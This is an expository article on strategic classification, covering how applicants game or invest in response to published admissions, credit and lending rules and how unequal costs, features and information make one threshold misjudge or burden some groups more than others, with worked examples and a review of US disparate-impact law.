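# Unequal effects of classifiers on groups that respond to them: differing costs and features, and rules that cannot fit everyone

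## What strategic classification is and how its effects on groups are judged

Strategic classification is the classification of people who know the rule and change what they do in response to it. For example, when a university admits students by test score, an applicant whose score is too low can buy test preparation that drills her in the format of the questions. This is called gaming, because it changes her features, the facts about her that the university observes, without changing her true qualification for university work. She can also study the subject, which is called investment, because she puts in effort to become truly qualified and her features change as a result.

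Gaming and real improvement are harder to tell apart in practice than in the models. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, use preparation for the SAT, the American admissions test, as their example of gaming, although they note that preparation courses also teach some of the content. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, distinguishes features that affect a person's true qualification from features that are only proxies for it. For example, a borrower who opens more credit cards may look more creditworthy to a scoring system without being any more likely to repay.

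Both gaming and investment take money, time and information, and some groups have less of these than others. Groups can also show the same qualification through different features, as when recommendation letters tend to describe competent men and competent women differently. The same rule can therefore be harder for one group to meet than another, or misjudge one group more often. Most of what researchers know about this comes from theorems about simplified models and from simulations, because observing the whole process would take controlled trials on real decisions.

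### The order of play

The institution, such as a university, lender or employer, moves first and publishes a rule. People then change their features if the gain from doing so exceeds the cost, and the institution classifies them on the features they end up with. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other replies to it. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) argue in *Strategic Classification* that keeping the rule secret is a poor defence against such responses, because rules leak, outsiders can infer them from past decisions, and regulators sometimes require disclosure.

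Suppose an applicant can game an admissions rule by buying preparation that raises her score, and admission is worth as much to her as the cost of raising it by ten points. She will buy preparation if she starts less than ten points below the published threshold, and otherwise she will leave her score as it is.

Investment involves more uncertainty, since a person who becomes qualified may still be turned down. Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, model the decision with two quantities. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of a group's qualified members whom the rule accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of its unqualified members whom the rule accepts. Let acceptance bring a reward *w*. A qualified person can expect *w* × TPR and an unqualified one *w* × FPR, so the expected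 gain from qualifying is

*w* × (TPR − FPR).

A person invests if this exceeds her own cost of becoming qualified. The false positive rate is subtracted because a rule that accepts many unqualified people already gives them much of the reward without investing.

The group's qualification rate, the share of its members who are truly qualified, is G(*w* × (TPR − FPR)), where G(*c*) is the share of the group whose cost is below *c*. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the reward *w* is 1, and the rule accepts 90% of qualified and 10% of unqualified members, then 80% of the group will invest.

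Next the institution retrains, picking the most profitable rule for the current population. It gains from each qualified person it accepts and loses from each unqualified one. The new rule changes the expected gain from qualifying, so people respond again, and the cycle continues. An equilibrium is a state that this cycle leaves unchanged, and it is stable if small disturbances die out.

The institution in this cycle is short-sighted because it fits its rule to current qualification rates and ignores how the rule will change them. In Hardt and colleagues' game, the institution moves once and works out the response in advance. Their model also allows only gaming, which never changes anyone's true qualification, whereas Liu and colleagues' model allows only investment.

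### Whether a perfect rule exists

How well an institution can do depends on its hypothesis class, the set of decision rules it can choose from. For a university that admits students based on one test, the class might be every possible cut-off score.

Suppose that in every group the applicants who score above 60 are qualified and the rest are not. A cut-off at 60 then classifies everyone correctly. This setting is realisable because some single rule in the class has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in every group.

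Now suppose that members of group A are qualified above 70 and members of group B above 60, perhaps because B's schools spend less time on the kind of question on the test, so a given score reflects more ability in a member of B. Each group has a perfect cut-off, but the two cut-offs differ. Liu and colleagues call this case group-realisable. If the university uses 60 for everyone, it admits unqualified members of A. If it uses 70, it turns away qualified members of B, and any cut-off in between makes both errors.

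In the hardest setting, no rule is perfect even for one group. If two applicants from the same group both score 65 but only one is ready for university, any cut-off gets one of them wrong. Real data tend to have this problem. In a sample of about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003, Liu and colleagues found that, within each racial group, the scores of people who repaid overlap heavily with the scores of people who defaulted.

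These levels depend on both the population and the hypothesis class, so an institution can sometimes change the level by changing the class. If the university can use group membership as well as the score, "70 for A, 60 for B" becomes a single permitted rule and the group-realisable case becomes realisable, though the law often restricts such use of group membership. This change does not help when scores overlap, because only new information about the applicants would separate the two people at 65.

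### Anticipating gaming when everyone faces the same costs

A classifier trained without accounting for gaming can do little better than guessing once people respond to it. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reports an experiment on spam data in which such a classifier was 81% accurate on unaltered inputs but only about 54% accurate once the inputs changed in response to it. Guessing would have been 50% accurate. The responses were simulated from an assumed cost function, so the figures illustrate the danger but do not measure how real spammers behave.

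Hardt and colleagues showed that a classifier can avoid much of this by anticipating how people will respond. In the university example, applicants are qualified if they start above 60. Suppose each is willing to do enough preparation to raise their score by up to ten points. If the university publishes a threshold of 60, everyone who starts above 50 gets in. If it publishes 70 instead, only those who start above 60 get in, so it admits exactly the qualified applicants. The published threshold exceeds the true one by the amount that applicants are willing to game. However, qualified applicants who start between 60 and 70 have to do preparation they should not have needed, and an accuracy figure does not include that burden.

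Hardt and colleagues' general theorem covers separable costs. In the simplest version, each set of features *x* has a value *g*(*x*), and moving from *x* to *y* costs *g*(*y*) − *g*(*x*), or nothing if *g*(*y*) is lower. Acceptance is scored as +1 and rejection as −1, so a person will change their features to gain acceptance if the change costs less than 2. The algorithm uses a sample of people whose true qualification the institution knows. For each candidate threshold on the *g* scale, it assumes that everyone within 2 units of the threshold will reach it, counts the resulting mistakes, and keeps the threshold with the fewest. Because the search runs along a single scale, it is fast even when the true pattern of qualification is complicated.

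The resulting accuracy is guaranteed to come as close as the institution likes to the strategic maximum, the best accuracy any rule could achieve once people respond. In the worst case, this takes a large sample. By the paper's bound, about 400,000 labelled examples are enough to come within ten percentage points of that maximum with 95% confidence.

The strategic maximum can be far below the accuracy the institution would have if nobody gamed the classifier. The two are equal in the university example because the score that is hard to raise also determines who is qualified. Hardt and colleagues open their paper with a feature that is easier to game, the number of books in a child's home, which correlates strongly with success at school. Parents who learn that a school counts books can buy ones that nobody reads. If books cost next to nothing, no threshold will make the count informative,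 and the best available rule ignores it. The common claim that an institution can anticipate gaming and lose almost no accuracy is therefore true relative to the strategic maximum, but only sometimes true relative to the accuracy it would have without gaming.

The result also leans on the form of the costs. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) observes that under separable costs, for any two sets of features, the move in one direction or the other must be free. Take one applicant with high grades and a low test score and another with the reverse. At least one of them could swap places with the other at no cost, which is hard to believe. For general costs Hardt and colleagues proved that even approximating the strategic maximum closely is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method exists unless P = NP, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still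 describes the global optimum as computationally intractable. (Performative prediction is the wider study of predictions that change the population they are about.)

For questions about groups, though, the most important assumption is that everyone faces the same cost function and the institution knows it. The university could undo gaming by adding ten points to its threshold because that was the right correction for every applicant. Suppose instead that members of group A would prepare enough to gain up to ten points for admission, while members of group B would gain only up to four because each point costs them more. A published threshold of 70 now shuts out qualified members of B who start between 60 and 66, while a threshold of 64 lets in unqualified members of A who start between 54 and 60. Hu and colleagues make the general point that an institution that must publish one rule for everybody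 will make errors it cannot remove, even if the true rule is the same for both groups and costs are separable within each. These errors come from unequal costs in a setting that would otherwise be realisable, so better data on who is qualified would not help.

### Two meanings of disparate impact

Papers in this field often call such results disparate impact, a phrase with a narrower meaning in American law. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) defines it as disproportionate, unjustified harm to a group from a seemingly neutral policy, regardless of intent. Disparate treatment requires a forbidden motive. The Supreme Court first applied the theory of disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), against an employer whose job criteria disproportionately excluded Black applicants and had no significant relation to job performance.

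A gap between groups creates liability only if the plaintiff shows that a specific practice causes it and that the gap is substantial. Under federal employment regulations, a gap generally counts as substantial when a group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The employer can respond that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, but the plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory practice would meet the same need.

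Federal enforcement against disparate impact has shrunk sharply since an April 2025 executive order told agencies to give such cases low priority. In June 2026 the Justice Department declared the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), that opinion does not amend Title VII, the employment statute, or end private or state-law claims. An employer that uses a hiring classifier can therefore still be sued. By contrast, Title VI, which bars race discrimination in federally funded programmes, including those at universities, allows no private suits over disparate impact. In July 2026 the Education Department also removed disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI rules, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds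 disparate impact rule* (2026).

Computer scientists use "disparate impact" for almost any difference in how a classifier affects groups, and they seldom ask whether the institution could justify it. The 80% test compares selection rates, while work on strategic classification tends to compare error rates, how much qualified people spend to get in, and the qualification rates that result. A university that admits 40% of each group passes the 80% test even if qualified members of one group spent five times as much on preparation as those of the other. "Unequal effects" is a safer phrase for such differences.

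### Fairness at one decision and fairness in the long run

A rule can also look fair when decisions are made and cause harm later. Suppose half the members of each of two groups are qualified. In group A, the rule accepts 90% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people. In group B, where it is less accurate at inferring qualification from features, it accepts 60% of qualified people and 40% of unqualified people. The rule accepts half of each group, so comparing acceptance rates would not reveal a problem.

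The expected gain from qualifying is 0.8*w* in group A but only 0.2*w* in group B. If the reward *w* is 0.625 and the costs of qualifying are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups, the qualification rate in the next round stays at 50% in A and drops to 12.5% in B. Under a perfect rule, both groups would have reached 62.5%. When the institution retrains, few members of group B are qualified, and the rule that now earns it the most may recognise those members even less reliably.

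Comparing error rates would have revealed the problem in this example, but not how far group B would fall. Finding that out requires following the cycle to its equilibria. Liu and colleagues compare equilibria by their stability, each group's qualification rate, how evenly qualified the groups are, and how much the institution earns.

Judging a classifier's long-run effects requires more assumptions than comparing its current decisions. An auditor can estimate true and false positive rates from one set of decisions if she learns how the rejected applicants would have turned out. That is already difficult, because a lender never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. To predict the next rounds, she also needs the reward, the distribution of costs in each group, and some confidence that effort produces qualification. Liu and colleagues mention a competent business owner who defaults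 on a loan because of an economic shock. For such borrowers, the link from investment to qualification is weaker than Liu and colleagues assume in their model.

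## Measuring how much more one group must pay to be accepted

An auditor can measure one unequal effect, the cost that qualified people in each group must bear to be accepted, without following the cycle of retraining to its end. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define this cost in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* and work out how it changes when an institution guards against gaming.

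### Social burden and social gap

A person's individual burden is the minimum cost of changing her features to be accepted, which is zero if the rule already accepts her. The social burden of a rule is the average individual burden among qualified people. Milli and colleagues scale costs so that acceptance is worth 1. If a lender's rule has a social burden of 0.4, qualified borrowers would have to give up, on average, 40% of what a loan is worth to them to get it.

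The social gap is the social burden on the disadvantaged group, B, minus the social burden on the advantaged group, A. An institution can train a classifier partly to keep this gap small, as in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022).

The average covers only qualified people, including those who would find the change too burdensome to make. Milli and colleagues leave out unqualified people because a loan can harm borrowers who go on to default, so it is unclear whether easier acceptance would help them.

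Milli and colleagues restrict the cost function for their theorems, though not for these definitions. They rank people by outcome likelihood, the probability that someone with given features is qualified. Moving to features with the same or a lower likelihood is free. Moving to a higher likelihood costs more the lower a person starts and the higher she aims. Two people with the same likelihood therefore face the same costs, whatever their features. Real costs can violate this assumption. A borrower with a short credit history and a borrower with large debts may be equally likely to repay, but the second can pay down her debts, while the first has to wait for her history to lengthen.

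Under this assumption, every classifier is equivalent to a threshold on likelihood, however many features it uses. An applicant who has to change her features will aim for the accepted features with the lowest likelihood, because they are the easiest to reach. A complicated rule therefore has the same accuracy and social burden as a cut-off at that likelihood.

### Why a stricter threshold costs qualified people more

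If nobody games, the most accurate rule accepts everyone whose likelihood is at least 0.5. Suppose that raising one's apparent likelihood by 0.1 costs 0.5, so people will raise it by up to 0.2 for an acceptance worth 1. As with the university's test scores, the most accurate published threshold is higher by the same 0.2, at 0.7. Raising the threshold up to 0.7 improves accuracy because the people it excludes are mostly unqualified. Raising it further reduces accuracy.

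Raising the threshold never lowers the social burden on qualified people. Once people respond, any threshold that is more accurate than a threshold of 0.5 also places a higher burden on qualified people. Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds for all costs of the kind they assume.

The institution does not have to move its threshold all the way to 0.7. Milli and colleagues give the example of an aid organisation using a classifier after a natural disaster. People in need may find it very costly to change their features, but money given to people who gamed the rule is no longer available to others who needed it. A threshold between the two extremes may serve the organisation best.

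The institution ends up at the top of this range because it commits to a rule in advance. If it instead had to choose a threshold that was still its best reply after people had responded (a Nash equilibrium), any threshold in an interval ending at 0.7 could qualify. The lower thresholds are somewhat less accurate but place less burden on people.

### When qualified members of one group score lower

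The burden can fall unequally even if raising a score by one point takes the same effort in every group. Milli and colleagues describe an employer that counts grammatical errors in job applications. Errors can come from carelessness, but careful applicants whose first language is not English also make them. Qualified non-native speakers therefore tend to score lower than qualified native speakers, even if the two groups are equally qualified overall.

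Suppose gaining a point costs α in both groups. If the institution raises its threshold slightly, every qualified person below it must gain more points to be accepted, while those well above it still need none. Each extra point therefore adds to a group's burden α times the share of its qualified members who are below the threshold. If that share is 30% in group A and 50% in group B, and α is 0.05, one more point adds about 0.015 to A's burden and 0.025 to B's, and the gap widens by 0.01.

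Adding up these increments from the bottom of the scale to a threshold τ gives the whole gap:

gap(τ) = α × ∫₀^τ [*F*B(*s*) − *F*A(*s*)] d*s*,

where *F*A(*s*) and *F*B(*s*) are the shares of each group's qualified members who score below *s*. If *F*B is larger than *F*A at every score, the gap is positive and grows with every increase in the threshold. Statisticians call this pattern first-order stochastic dominance. It is a stronger condition than a lower average, since it requires B's qualified members to be behind all along the scale.

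For costs that are not linear, Milli and colleagues also require that starting a point higher save a person at least as much when the threshold is high as when it is low. Linear costs meet this condition, as do costs that rise more steeply the more points a person needs. A nearly flat fee violates it. If a preparation course charges almost the same however many points a customer needs, a very high threshold makes nearly everyone in both groups pay the fee, and the gap between what the two groups pay shrinks.

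### When one group pays more for the same change

The second result concerns groups whose qualified members have the same features but differ in how hard it is for them to change those features. Milli and colleagues give the example of universities that stop the tenure clock for a year after a child is born. Men got more research done during that year than women, who did more of the childcare, and the gap between their tenure rates grew.

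Suppose that every change costs members of B κ times what it costs members of A, with κ greater than 1. Since the two groups start from the same features, B's average cost is also κ times A's. Writing *S*(A) for the social burden on group A, the gap is

κ × *S*(A) − *S*(A) = (κ − 1) × *S*(A).

*S*(A) never falls as the threshold rises, so the gap never falls either.

Suppose two qualified borrowers both have a credit score of 50. Each additional point costs the borrower from group A 0.05 and the borrower from group B 0.10, so κ is 2. A loan is worth 1 to each of them. The lender publishes a threshold of 58, then raises it to 65 to keep out people who game their scores.

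| Published threshold | Cost to A | Cost to B | Gap in cost | Net gain to A | Net gain to B | Gap in net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 65 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

At 58, both borrowers pay and get the loan. At 65, the borrower from B would have to spend more than the loan is worth, so she gives up and the lender wrongly rejects her. In Hu and colleagues' model, this error falls only on the group with higher costs.

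The last column shows how much the result depends on the choice of measure. The gap nearly doubles when measured by cost, but shrinks when measured by net gain, which is what each borrower ends up with. It shrinks because the borrower from B has no gain left to lose, while the gain of the borrower from A keeps falling. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that when measured by net gain, group B is still never better off than A, but the gap need not grow with the threshold. They prefer to count costs because net gain is meaningful only if people respond optimally, which they doubt. The social gap therefore includes costs that nobody incurred, and an auditor could make this clear by also reporting the share of qualified people who give up.

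Groups may well differ in both their scores and their costs. Neither theorem strictly covers this case, but if costs are proportional the gap splits neatly in two. Let *S*′ be the burden that group B would bear if its members paid A's prices. Then

gap = (κ − 1) × *S*′ + (*S*′ − *S*(A)).

The first term comes from B's higher prices and the second from its lower scores. Suppose the borrower from B had started at 45 instead of 50. At a threshold of 58 she would need 13 points at 0.10 each, or 1.30, which is 0.90 more than the borrower from A. Her higher price accounts for 0.65 of the difference and her lower score for 0.25. Separating the two is useful because they have different remedies. A subsidy can lower the price, while better features might correct the score.

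### The credit-score study

Milli and colleagues applied both results to 301,536 American credit scores, the 2003 sample that Liu and colleagues also used. The scores run from 0 to 100, and 58 is a typical cut-off for loans at prime rates. A borrower counts as having defaulted if she fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months.

In the data, people with higher scores are more likely to repay, as the theory requires. Among borrowers who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, and at every score, the share of borrowers below it was at least as large for Black borrowers as for white ones.

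The costs, however, are assumptions. Milli and colleagues supposed that each point costs a fixed amount α, tried several values of α, and computed the gap at every threshold from 0 to 100. By the formula above, the gap is α times a quantity that comes from the data, so their finding that it grows with the threshold holds for any α. But doubling α doubles the gap, so the study does not estimate the gap's actual size.

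They then supposed that each point costs Black borrowers κ times as much, and the gap grew faster when κ was larger. They expected κ to exceed 1 because reducing debt raises a credit score, and the wage gap between Black and white workers makes reducing debt harder for Black borrowers. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. Paying off debt may also make a borrower more likely to repay her next loan. That would make it partly an investment, but their model allows only gaming.

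The calculation also treats the recorded scores as the scores people had before any gaming. Lenders already relied on credit scores, and Milli and colleagues note that creditworthy people routinely open new credit lines just to improve their scores. If a borrower had already spent money to raise her score from 50 to 60, the calculation gives her a burden of zero at a threshold of 58. The study may therefore miss some of the burden borrowers had already borne.

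### Unequal information

The individual burden is the lowest cost at which a person can be accepted, and she has to know the rule to find the cheapest way to meet it. Suppose a borrower at 50 can gain points for 0.05 each, but half of what she spends goes to changes the lender ignores. Reaching 58 then costs her 0.80 instead of 0.40, as if each point cost twice as much. Milli and colleagues also treat poor information as a higher cost. Their example is high-achieving students from low-income families, many of whom do not apply to selective colleges even though financial aid would typically make those colleges cheaper for them.

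*Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) models how such differences arise. The institution keeps its scoring rule secret, and people infer it from the scores that others they know received. They can learn only about features that vary among those people. If nobody in a borrower's circle has ever had a mortgage, she cannot tell how a mortgage would affect her score, so she does not change that feature.

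Changes in this model affect a person's true quality, so they count as investment. Bechavod and colleagues therefore measure how much each group improves instead of its costs. For example, suppose quality is 0.8 times one feature plus 0.6 times another. Members of A have learned about both features, and members of B only about the second. Everyone has the same quadratic costs, under which people change each feature by the weight they believe it carries. Among weights whose squares sum to 1, total improvement is greatest with about 0.55 on the first feature and 0.83 on the second. The second weight is larger because both groups respond to that feature, but A still improves by 0.94 and B by only 0.50.

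Bechavod and colleagues prove that, when costs are equal, this difference cannot exceed the distance between what the two groups can see of the true weights. In the example that distance is 0.8 and the difference is 0.44, so the difference can be well below the limit. It was also below the limit in their simulations on Taiwanese credit data and American census data. The difference was 0.05 against a limit of 0.52 when they split the Taiwanese borrowers by education, and 0.66 against 0.89 when they split the American data by country of origin. They had no data on what these people knew about any scoring rule, so they inferred each group's knowledge from the main ways in which its members' features varied.

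In this model, unequal information never makes a group worse off if one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's. If costs differ in a more complicated way, a group's true quality can fall even when the institution chooses its rule to maximise total improvement.

Publishing the rule gives both groups the same information, but people who can change their features more easily can make more use of that information. Suppose only one feature counts. If everyone knew this, members of A would raise their scores by 1, and members of B, whose costs are higher, would raise theirs by 0.5. If only A knew at first, publishing the rule cuts the difference in score gains from 1 to 0.5. If neither group knew, publishing it creates a difference of 0.5.

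*The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) analyses this problem for people who start with a belief about the rule and update it when the institution releases a noisy description. Releasing more information narrows the gap in score gains between the groups under every possible rule only if the low-cost group already knew everything the high-cost group knew. It widens the gap under every possible rule only if the reverse was true. After subtracting what people spend, the gap can be smallest at an intermediate level of disclosure.

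A regulator would find it hard to aim for that level, because it depends on both groups' costs and prior beliefs. Withholding information also leads people to waste effort on the wrong features. These results are theorems about linear scoring rules and normally distributed noise, and Avasarala and colleagues do not test them against data on what people believe.

### Estimating the costs

Most researchers assume the costs these calculations need. Podimata notes that researchers in this field generally assume the institution knows people's cost functions. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) uses a fixed cost per unit of each feature, such as hours of test preparation. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) describes the usual choice as the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far someone's features have moved while accounting for how the features vary together.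 Neither form gives the actual cost to a borrower of raising a credit score by one point.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured costs directly in a field experiment in Kenya. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners around Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app imitated those of digital lenders, which score borrowers on such data, but financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans. In some weeks, participants had no reason to change their behaviour, which gave a baseline. In others, the researchers paid them to change one randomly chosen behaviour, for example by offering three Kenyan shillings for each text sent, up to a total of 250 shillings.

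The researchers inferred the cost of changing a behavior from how much participants changed it when paid. They assumed quadratic costs, under which each additional text is harder to send than the last. A person then sends extra texts until the cost of the next one equals the payment, so dividing the payment per text by the number of extra texts gives the cost parameter. For each US cent offered per text, participants sent about 25 more texts a week. For each cent offered per person called during working hours, they called only about 0.5 more people. The estimated cost parameter for outgoing calls was about 17 times that for outgoing texts.

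Participants who reported good technical skills found gaming about 10% easier. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy as people at the 10th. This second ratio is not an estimate of κ, because it compares individuals rather than groups. It also depends on the researchers' choice to shrink their estimates for individuals heavily to reduce noise. Technical skill was the only personal characteristic by which they let ease of gaming vary, so the experiment offers a method for estimating κ between groups such as richer and poorer borrowers, but does not provide an estimate.

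Some evidence suggests that the estimated costs are good enough to be useful. A later version of the paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), reports that publishing a standard decision rule worsened its performance by 23%, while publishing one that accounted for the estimated costs worsened performance by only 9.3%. Björkegren and colleagues knew of no other work that had estimated such a rule and tested it against real gaming. The comparison between the two rules is a better test of the costs of different behaviours than of differences between people.

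Few lenders or auditors could run such an experiment, so Björkegren and colleagues also asked 177 people to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. Those surveyed included researchers, staff at the Nairobi centre that ran the study and online workers in the United States. The costs implied by their predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs, but were too low. Such predictions could help an auditor see which features are easiest to game, but she would underestimate the social burden if she used them without adjustment. The predictions were also about Kenyan phone users in general, so they don't show whether experts can judge how costs differ between groups.

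The definition of burden sets the value of acceptance to 1, so even an accurate cost in money has to be divided by what acceptance is worth to the person paying it. If two borrowers pay the same amount to gain a point but a loan is worth half as much to one of them, her burden is twice as high. An auditor therefore has to estimate what acceptance is worth to each group as well as what it costs them to change their features.

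Costs may also change when the rule does. *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets* (2025) considers features that people buy from sellers, at prices that depend on demand and therefore on the classifier. If a university raises its threshold and more applicants want test preparation, tutors may charge more. A social gap computed from the old prices would then be too low.

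## Predicting which group the errors fall on when gaming costs differ

Some qualified people give up because meeting the published threshold would cost them more than acceptance is worth, and the institution then wrongly rejects them. An auditor who has estimated each group's costs can predict both these errors and the social burden. Hu and colleagues show how, and prove that under their assumptions the errors always favour the group with lower costs.

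### The perfect threshold for each group

In the simplest version of the model, each applicant starts with a score *x* between 0 and 1 and belongs to the advantaged group A or the disadvantaged group B. For a member of group *m*, raising the score from *x* to *y* costs *c*ₘ(*y*) − *c*ₘ(*x*), where *c*ₘ increases with the score. Any given increase costs a member of B at least as much as it costs a member of A. Costs can differ even when prices are the same, because the same fee for a preparation course is a bigger sacrifice for a poorer applicant.

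Members of group *m* are qualified if they start at or above their group's true threshold τₘ, and B's true threshold is no higher than A's. The institution knows all of this but must publish one rule for everyone. It incurs one penalty for each unqualified person it accepts and another for each qualified person it rejects.

Suppose the institution faced only group *m*. Acceptance is worth 1, so a person who starts exactly at τₘ will spend up to 1 on raising her score. The highest score she can reach is

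σₘ = *c*ₘ⁻¹(*c*ₘ(τₘ) + 1).

If the institution publishes σₘ as its threshold, it classifies the whole group correctly, because reaching it is worthwhile only for people who start at or above τₘ.

Suppose the true threshold is 0.5 in both groups, and raising a score by one unit costs 4 in group A and 10 in group B. Members of A will raise their scores by up to 1/4 and members of B by up to 1/10. The perfect published threshold is therefore 0.75 for A and 0.60 for B.

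### Why the errors favour the low-cost group

The table shows what happens when the institution publishes one threshold for both groups.

| Published threshold | A gets in from | B gets in from | Errors in A | Errors in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.45 | accepts unqualified people | accepts unqualified people |
| 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.50 | accepts unqualified people | none |
| 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.58 | accepts unqualified people | rejects qualified people |
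| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.65 | none | rejects qualified people |
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.70 | rejects qualified people | rejects qualified people |

An institution that wants to avoid errors would set its threshold between 0.60 and 0.75, however it weighs the two kinds of error. Raising the threshold from 0.55 to 0.60 shuts out unqualified people from both groups and still admits everyone who is qualified. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.75 lets in more qualified people from both groups without admitting anyone unqualified.

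Within that range, the institution can wrongly accept only members of A and wrongly reject only members of B. At 0.68, it accepts an applicant from A who started at 0.45 and rejects a better applicant from B who started at 0.55.

Without gaming, a threshold of 0.5 would classify everyone correctly, because qualification means the same thing in both groups. Unequal costs alone make the problem only group-realisable, meaning that each group has a perfect threshold but no single threshold is perfect for both. Subsidising B's gaming would bring the two perfect thresholds closer together, although Hu and colleagues show that a subsidy can leave both groups worse off.

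The direction of the errors depends on the assumption that B's true threshold is no higher than A's. Hu and colleagues defend this assumption with evidence that SAT scores are skewed by race even before anyone games them, so that a lower score can reflect the same ability. If B's true threshold were 0.65 instead, its perfect published threshold would be 0.75, the same as A's, and one rule would fit both groups. If it were 0.70, the errors would reverse, and the institution would wrongly accept members of B and wrongly reject members of A. An auditor should therefore compute both perfect thresholds before predicting which group the errors favor, because the wrongful acceptances go to the group whose perfect threshold is higher.

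A group's perfect threshold also has to lie within the range of possible scores. If raising a score by one unit cost members of A only 1.5, their perfect threshold would be about 1.17, which is above the maximum score. Some unqualified members of A could then reach any threshold the institution published.

### How the institution chooses within the range

The institution's choice of threshold between 0.60 and 0.75 depends on the penalty for each kind of error, the sizes of the groups and how many people start near the true threshold. Suppose starting scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in each group. At a threshold of 0.68, the institution wrongly accepts 7% of A and wrongly rejects 8% of B. Within this range, each 0.01 increase in the threshold lowers A's error rate by one percentage point and raises B's by the same amount. If the groups are the same size and both errors carry the same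 penalty, all thresholds in the range are equally good for the institution.

If A makes up 80% of applicants, the same institution will choose 0.75, which makes no errors on A. It then misclassifies only 3% of all applicants, compared with 12% at 0.60, but this low overall rate hides the wrongful rejection of 30% of B's qualified applicants. The institution would prefer 0.60 only if wrongly rejecting someone were more than four times as bad for it as wrongly accepting someone.

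Which group the errors fall on also depends on whether costs are convex or concave. Hu and colleagues prove this for groups of equal size, with equal penalties, evenly spread scores and costs in A that are a fixed fraction of those in B. If costs are convex, meaning that each further point costs more the higher a person's score already is, the institution classifies A perfectly and all the errors fall on B. If costs are concave, meaning that each further point costs less, the institution classifies B perfectly and wrongly accepts some members of A.

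A small rise in the published threshold puts it out of reach for some people in each group. Those people start lower on the scale in A than in B. When costs are convex, a point costs less to gain low on the scale than high on it, so the added cost of reaching the new threshold is equivalent to more points at A's starting level than at B's. The lowest starting score that gets in therefore rises faster in A. Because this removes more errors from A than it adds to B, the institution keeps raising the threshold until it reaches A's perfect threshold. Concave costs reverse the comparison.

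The next table applies this to the example, with a true threshold of 0.5 and costs in the same ratio of 4 to 10.

| Costs *c*A and *c*B | Share of A wrongly accepted at B's perfect threshold | Share of B wrongly rejected at A's perfect threshold | Institution's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4√*x* and 10√*x* (concave) | 19% | 23% | B's threshold |
| 4*x* and 10*x* (linear) | 15% | 15% | no preference |
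| 4*x*² and 10*x*² (convex) | 18% | 13% | A's threshold |

If the last few points on a test are the hardest to gain, costs are convex and the errors fall on B. But the differences in the table are small enough that group size can outweigh them. If A were four times as large as B, the institution would choose A's perfect threshold in all three cases.

### Rules that use several features

Most institutions look at more than one feature, and people can choose which to game. Hu and colleagues extend their result to this case for linear costs, where each additional unit of a given feature costs the same. An applicant then puts her effort into whichever feature raises her score most per unit of cost.

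Suppose applicants are qualified if 0.6 times their test score plus 0.4 times their essay score is at least 0.5. Raising the test score by one unit costs 3 in group A and 12 in group B, and raising the essay score by one unit costs 4 in A and 5 in B. By spending 1, a member of A can raise her combined score by 0.6/3 = 0.20 through the test but only 0.10 through the essay, so she takes a test preparation course. A member of B can gain 0.05 through the test and 0.08 through the essay, so she hires an essay coach. If the university keeps the true weights, the threshold that admits exactly the qualified applicants is 0.70 for A and 0.58 for B. At a common threshold of 0.64, members of A get in if their combined score before gaming is at least 0.44, while members of B need at least 0.56.

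The same correction is useful when no rule is perfect even before gaming. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* shows that if everyone faces the same linear costs, the institution can take the linear rule that is most accurate without gaming and raise its threshold by the largest score increase that anyone would find worth the cost. This gives the most accurate linear rule when people game.

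A university could also change the weights, perhaps counting the essay more because its price differs less between the groups. Hu and colleagues' theorem also covers such rules. Under the theorem, any rule that isn't plainly worse than some alternative accepts every qualified member of A and no unqualified member of B.

The part about A has a simple proof. If a rule rejects some qualified members of A, the university can also admit anyone who meets A's perfect rule. No unqualified person in either group can afford to meet that rule, so this change corrects those errors without adding new ones.

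Hu and colleagues say only that an analogous argument works for the part about B. The analogous change would be to require everyone to meet B's perfect rule as well as the original one. But this can create new errors if the two rules reward different features, because a qualified applicant may be able to afford either the test preparation or the essay coaching, but not both. The prediction that no unqualified member of B gets in is therefore safe when the university keeps the true weights, but less so when it changes them.

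### If the institution has the costs wrong

An institution that misjudges costs can publish a threshold outside the sensible range. Suppose it publishes 0.75 because it believes that raising a score by one unit costs members of A 4, when the true cost is 8. A's perfect threshold is then 0.625, so the institution rejects qualified members of both groups, though B still does worse.

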